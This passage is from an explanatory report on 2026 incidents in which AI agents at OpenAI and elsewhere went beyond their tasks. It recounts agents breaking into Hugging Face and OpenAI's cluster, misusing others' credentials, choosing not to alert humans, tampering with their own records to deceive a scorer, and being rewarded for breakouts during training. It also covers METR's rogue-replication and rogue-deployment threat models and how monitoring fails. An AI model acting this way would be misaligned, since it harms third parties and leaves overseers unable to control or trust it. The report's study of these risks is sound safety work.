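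The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but most of those that had doubts carried on. One justified this by saying that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part. The agents' scruples were sometimes selective. While the group was breaking into the company that stored a private dataset, one agent asked the board whether it could email the dataset's owner to ask for access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (getting access by manipulating people), and the first agent obeyed.

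A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Agents also tampered with some of the records of their own actions, apparently to deceive the automated scorer rather than the people who might read them.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

Tasks that may have had no solution were a major cause of the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

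ExploitGym's developers estimate that an even larger share, 30% to 40%, can't be solved in the intended way. Both figures may be right, since OpenAI's scorer would have accepted a correct flag however the agent got it.

OpenAI let some of the agents do far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and the more reasoning an agent was allowed, the more likely it was to end up on the board. Agents with more time may simply have more chances to come across the board, or they may turn to forbidden methods once they have run out of permitted ones. OpenAI favours the second explanation, and the concentration of board use on unsolved tasks supports it. Under either explanation, a short test would underestimate how often the same model oversteps in a long job.

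OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice website and make it show a particular update time, which the website had no way to set. The agent searched its surroundings, gained full control of the machine, changed the time directly and was rewarded for completing the task. In another task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward.

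OpenAI searched the records of one training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents probed beyond the limits of their tasks increasingly often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI suspects that the habit grew out of legitimate training in which agents used a tool meant for working together.

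This explanation is more specific than the theorems about power-seeking. If training rewards finished tasks, and some tasks can only be finished by getting more access, it will teach a model to get more access. But the evidence is only a correlation. Agents may have probed more partly because they were becoming more capable, and OpenAI reported no comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

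### Disabled safeguards and an unreleased model

OpenAI points out that the agents were running without the protections its customers get. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It had also given the agents only a simple system prompt, the standing instructions a model works under. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. With the scaffold and system prompt from its commercial products, the rate fell by more than 99%.

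This is one of the most encouraging results in the report because it suggests a developer can greatly reduce the problem without retraining the model. It also means that a model's propensity depends partly on the scaffold around it. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, says only that the rate "can" fall this far, and gives the ratio between the two rates but not the rates themselves.

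A hundredfold reduction may also be less protective than it sounds when a developer runs many agents. If 4% of 30,000 agents would look for a way out, that is 1,200 agents, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave 12. In July, a single agent found the 14 credentials that the others then used. Customers' agents don't normally share a package service, so their discoveries would be less likely to spread. But a large company running thousands of agents on the same internal systems could recreate OpenAI's conditions.

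The missing protections can't fully explain what the agents did. The first notes and the first use of a stranger's token came from agents working on a spreadsheet and a protein file, and nobody had told them to attack anything. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part than the research model, but its agents also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data. GPT-5.6 Sol also misused stored login tokens while working for an ordinary user. Developers will always have unreleased models running with fewer safeguards, because they have to test the models before they know which safeguards are necessary.

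The May incidents are the closest parallel for the firm with the invoicing program. Its agent probably won't join a group of hundreds, but it may well get a task it can't complete because a file is missing. Its response may depend heavily on whether it has a way to stop and report the problem. OpenAI says it is now training its models to do that.

### Limits on the outside investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They focused on events from 7 to 13 July, so they could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, what happened to OpenAI's own systems afterwards, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. OpenAI is therefore the only source for its findings about training. The investigators also had no access to the research model, so they could not run experiments like the ones that changed Anthropic's view of its own incidents.

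OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report. It let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning directly, so they paraphrased the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

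A less obvious weakness is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

These limits affect some findings more than others. The counts of agents and messages are reliable because they come from a copy of the board, and the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They estimate that their transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. The account of the damage at Hugging Face is also reliable, because the company reconstructed it separately. The claims about motives, doubts and self-sacrifice depend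 much more on the AI model's interpretation. The investigators say the agents' instructions clearly limited each one to the intended flaw in its target program, but Forlini adds that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions.

### How alarming the incident is

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave the most alarming interpretation, writing in a personal capacity. Six months earlier, researchers knew of cheating such as a single agent editing the tests it had to pass. Cotra felt the incident was more than halfway from that kind of cheating to AI systems taking over. Cotra expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, where they could weaken the systems meant to find them and recruit newer models. Platformer reported that Cotra's account helped start a new debate about whether lawmakers should do more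 to control the pace of AI development.

Willison (2026) relayed the software developer Martin Alderson's observation that Hugging Face is unusually easy to attack because its business involves running models and code from strangers. Success there doesn't show that agents could get into a typical bank. This is a fair point about Hugging Face, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's own cluster, which the agents also took over.

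It is very hard to believe that the incident was a bad marketing stunt, a possibility Alderson raised in a headline. Hugging Face detected the attack independently, and outsiders later examined thousands of the messages.

Another objection is that words like "sacrifice" and "collective" make the agents sound more human than they are. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, host Dwarkesh Patel mentions critics who doubt that an agent gives anything up if it thinks its task is already lost. The agents did use these words, but they learned to write from human text. The objection concerns what was going on inside the models, such as whether they cared about each other. It doesn't change the record of what they did or the data Hugging Face lost.

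The most important disagreement is about how far the agents' behaviour would carry over to larger goals. All their effort went into passing a test, and they showed little interest in hiding from people. Cotra accepts that they were not trying very hard to be stealthy or to plan for the long term, but thinks they could easily have done both if they had been trying to deceive human investigators instead of a scorer. The July records can't confirm this, because the agents in them had a different aim. But the agents did demonstrate many of the practical skills such deception would require, such as dividing up work, passing on access and continuing after individual agents had stopped.

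Cotra's forecast also depends on how companies respond. OpenAI shut down the research model, paused some of its training and began to monitor far more of its agents' reasoning. The July agents had gone weeks without anyone stopping them, in an environment run by people who had not yet imagined that the agents would work together.

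## What limits agents outside the laboratory

OpenAI supplied the models and processors throughout for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the agents stopped when it ended their runs. An agent outside a company's systems would have to find somewhere to run, pay for it or take it, and keep it after people noticed. Researchers disagree about how hard this would be, and most tests leave out at least one of these problems.

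### METR's "rogue replication" model

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes the danger of rogue agents, which operate without any human control. They acquire money and computing power, use these to run more copies of themselves, and evade attempts to shut them down. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, METR's view is that the agents could eventually do as much work as millions of people.

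METR looked for a decisive barrier to growth on that scale and found none. It mainly estimated income from one common type of email fraud, where rogue agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market. It thought basic identity checks probably wouldn't stop capable agents from getting hardware, and that authorities would struggle to shut down agents that hid well.

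The income estimate assumes the market share, but METR had no evidence that agents could win it from the criminals who already compete for that money. Although METR found no decisive barrier, several obstacles that an agent could overcome separately might together keep the number of rogue agents small, especially while agents make frequent mistakes.

According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR gave low priority to a separate evaluation threshold for rogue replication. It preferred to test general autonomy and adaptability, which matter for other dangers too. Anthropic and OpenAI also reduced the role of replication in their safety frameworks.

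In 2024, METR had to reason mostly about future agents. Since then, models have copied themselves in laboratories, and agents have used other people's credentials without being told to. The remaining obstacles therefore matter more than they did when agents failed at the basic steps.

### Identity checks and payment

Companies that rent out servers usually ask for a name and a means of payment. The first RepliBench results, from April 2025, suggested that such checks were a real obstacle. RepliBench reported that models struggled to pass financial services' identity checks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on most other work, and Air and colleagues note that it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task.

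The incidents of 2026 don't show that agents have overcome this limit. Mythos 5 failed to pay for a phone number. OpenAI's agents did open accounts on Hugging Face, but that requires much less than opening a bank account.

More often, agents used something that another person had already paid for, such as a storage account or a wallet of test currency. Identity checks control who can open an account, so they do little to stop an agent from using one that somebody else opened. METR may therefore have been right to doubt that these checks would be decisive, even though agents have seldom been able to pass the strict ones.

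A human accomplice would also make the checks less useful, because that person could supply the identity and the money. Air and colleagues treat a person deliberately releasing a self-replicating agent as a separate threat from an agent acting on its own initiative. Evidence that agents are bad at getting identities and money for themselves is therefore little reassurance about criminals.

### The size and hardware needs of models

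Air and colleagues regard hardware as a serious obstacle, because few servers have the graphics processors that the models in their experiments needed.

Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic think this obstacle is weakening. In October 2026, they wrote that small models might be only months from being able to copy themselves on household devices such as smart ovens. They expected the spread to be slow, with the number of copies taking days to double, but hard to stop because there would be no central point to switch off. Anthropic also pointed out that the supply of computers able to run models is growing inside and outside data centres, according to *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

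The evidence for this is weaker than the forecast suggests. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps from the tests in which models completed the whole process.

The two groups disagree less than it seems. Models that can break into a machine and set up a copy of themselves have so far needed expensive hardware, while those that fit on cheap devices still make mistakes when they combine the steps. Hardware will remain an obstacle as long as the skilled models are too large for cheap devices, but it will matter less as small models improve.

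### Guarded weights

The protection developers get from guarding their weights depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute used outside data to estimate the general gap at four to eight months.

AISI later measured the gap in cybersecurity, which is more relevant here. In mid-2026, it found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, also trailed the leading American closed models.

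Guarding the weights of the best models therefore seems to delay the danger by about half a year, at least for the skills in these tests. The delay may be longer for work an agent must sustain for months, because a small difference in reliability matters more over a long job. Even a half-year delay gives defenders some time to find and fix weaknesses with a stronger model than a rogue agent would have.

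The takeover of OpenAI's research cluster in July raised doubts about how well developers protect their assets, although it didn't test the security of model weights.

### Copying a scaffold without the weights

An agent may be able to make a useful copy of itself without copying its weights. Suppose the firm's invoicing agent runs on a closed model. Its instructions, notes on past work and scaffold are all small files. If the agent put them on another computer, and the new copy had a paid account with the model's provider, the copy could keep using the same model without needing a graphics processor.

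The Fudan group would not call this self-replication, because the copy depends on the provider. But someone who received an email from the copy could not tell the difference. On this argument, hardware and guarded weights are weaker obstacles, but the agent still needs a way to pay.

Text can spread with even less. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which a harmful prompt passed from one AI application to the next. Each application already had a model, so only the prompt had to be copied.

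People usually reply that the provider can cut off such a copy, since every request goes through the provider's servers. The provider can close the account, or it can withdraw the model, which stops all the copies that rely on it at once. This makes them much easier to stop than a copy with its own weights, which can keep running without anyone's permission.

Those who worry about scaffold copying answer that an agent could move to another provider or to an open-weight model, so no single company could stop it. But the copy would have the new model's abilities and might behave differently or refuse to continue. A weaker model might also be unable to use the notes it inherited, much as Qwen3-32B often failed to follow the written skills in its scaffold.

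There is little direct evidence about whether agents would switch providers when someone tries to cut them off. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, described Irregular's retraining experiment as model switching, but the agent did not change providers, and nobody was trying to cut it off.

The provider must also notice the copy before it can act. If the copy only fixed invoices, its requests would look much like other customers' requests. A copy that attacked other systems would be easier to recognise, though it could do damage before the provider acted.

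### Detection and revocation

Detection was often slow in 2026, even when organisations had complete records of their own agents. AISI took three days to notice its agents' unsanctioned actions, OpenAI took three months to discover the payment in test currency, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent for its first search because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. That search missed a set of test runs that also had internet access.

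A hosting company would see less than these organisations did. It might notice unusual traffic or receive a complaint from a victim, but it normally couldn't read the reasoning of an agent running on a customer's server.

Monitoring is also becoming less dependable. Developers typically have one advanced model read another's actions and written reasoning. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening.

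People usually acted quickly once they understood what was happening. GitHub helped AISI remove what its agents had left on the site. But revoking access is less effective if defenders miss some of it. At both AISI and OpenAI, later agents used access that earlier ones had left behind.

Replication would make the problem harder because defenders would have to disable every copy, as Air and colleagues stress. METR is pessimistic about the authorities for similar reasons. But the recorded incidents did end, and defenders had several ways to end them, from closing accounts to stopping the model. The agents in those incidents depended on their operators' computers and mostly weren't trying to hide from people, so the record doesn't show how defenders would fare against an independent, careful agent.

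### The cost of staying in operation

An agent may need to succeed only once to break into a server, but staying there takes continual work because rent comes due, updates break software, and companies close accounts. Agents also did worst at the late stages of RepliBench.

There is less evidence about whether an agent could earn enough to cover its own running costs. METR's income estimate suggests that enough money is available from crime, but none of the recorded agents supported itself with its own earnings. ROME's developers reported no income from its mining, and OpenAI's research model paid its small fee with a stranger's tokens.

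Cost and detection also affect each other. An agent that uses computing power without paying avoids the bill but gives the machine's owner a reason to look for it. Paying is less likely to annoy the host, but the agent then needs an income and an account in somebody's name. This is a reason to doubt estimates that consider each obstacle separately, including METR's in 2024.

### Agents inside AI companies

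An agent that a developer uses internally avoids many of these obstacles, because the developer already runs the model and pays for the processors. METR studied this situation in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

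METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It assessed their means (which harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could get past the companies' safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

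The word "plausibly" matters because METR did not report that such a deployment had happened. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes the kind it had in mind as "minimal". But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

The events at OpenAI that summer fit this judgement fairly well. Hundreds of agents worked together for days before staff understood what the agents were doing. Nobody had approved their joint project, but OpenAI had launched each agent, so they weren't quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense. The project wasn't very robust, because it depended on runs that OpenAI could end.

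The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, which makes it more independent than METR's work under earlier arrangements with developers. However, each company could remove its private information from the text, and could have withdrawn silently before approving that information's release. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but if these arrangements biased the report, they probably made it too favorable to the companies.

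### AISI narrows a grant

An organisation can take back an ability it granted too broadly, as AISI did after its own incident. Before July, the institute routinely gave agents open internet access in this kind of cybersecurity test. The access was meant for downloading tools, but it also let agents contact strangers, which nobody had intended.

AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it was too slow to revisit that decision as models improved. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because that had not seemed necessary. The grant had become unreasonable for newer models without any change in its wording.

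The AI Security Institute promised three changes before it resumed its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Staff would have to justify giving agents internet access instead of allowing it by default. New monitoring would cover each test as it ran and could block actions outside the test's scope. The institute would also redesign its tests on the assumption that a capable model may overstep, and check that agents could solve each task in the intended way. On 1 October, the institute reported that it had made these changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing.

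It described the work as unfinished. AISI had already warned in its incident report that no organisation's defences stay sufficient indefinitely, and that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. The changes reduce what agents can access without making the models less inclined to seek that access.

Tighter network controls also leave other gaps. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

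### No confirmed case of a self-sustaining system

As of 5 December 2026, no AI system has been publicly confirmed to have sustained itself outside its operators' control. Anthropic said in October that it had found no fully uncontrolled program that could replicate autonomously, according to 凤凰网. A year earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had reported no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

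The agents in the Hugging Face attack acted without their operators' knowledge, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers. Some headlines could give a different impression. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (July 2026) described the attack as an AI system acting on its own.

The lack of a confirmed case is fairly good evidence against a large population of rogue agents, because they would probably leave unpaid bills, strange traffic and victims who complained. It is weaker evidence against a few that avoid notice, because developers took months to discover some of what their own agents had done, and nobody has a complete record of the agents that other people run.
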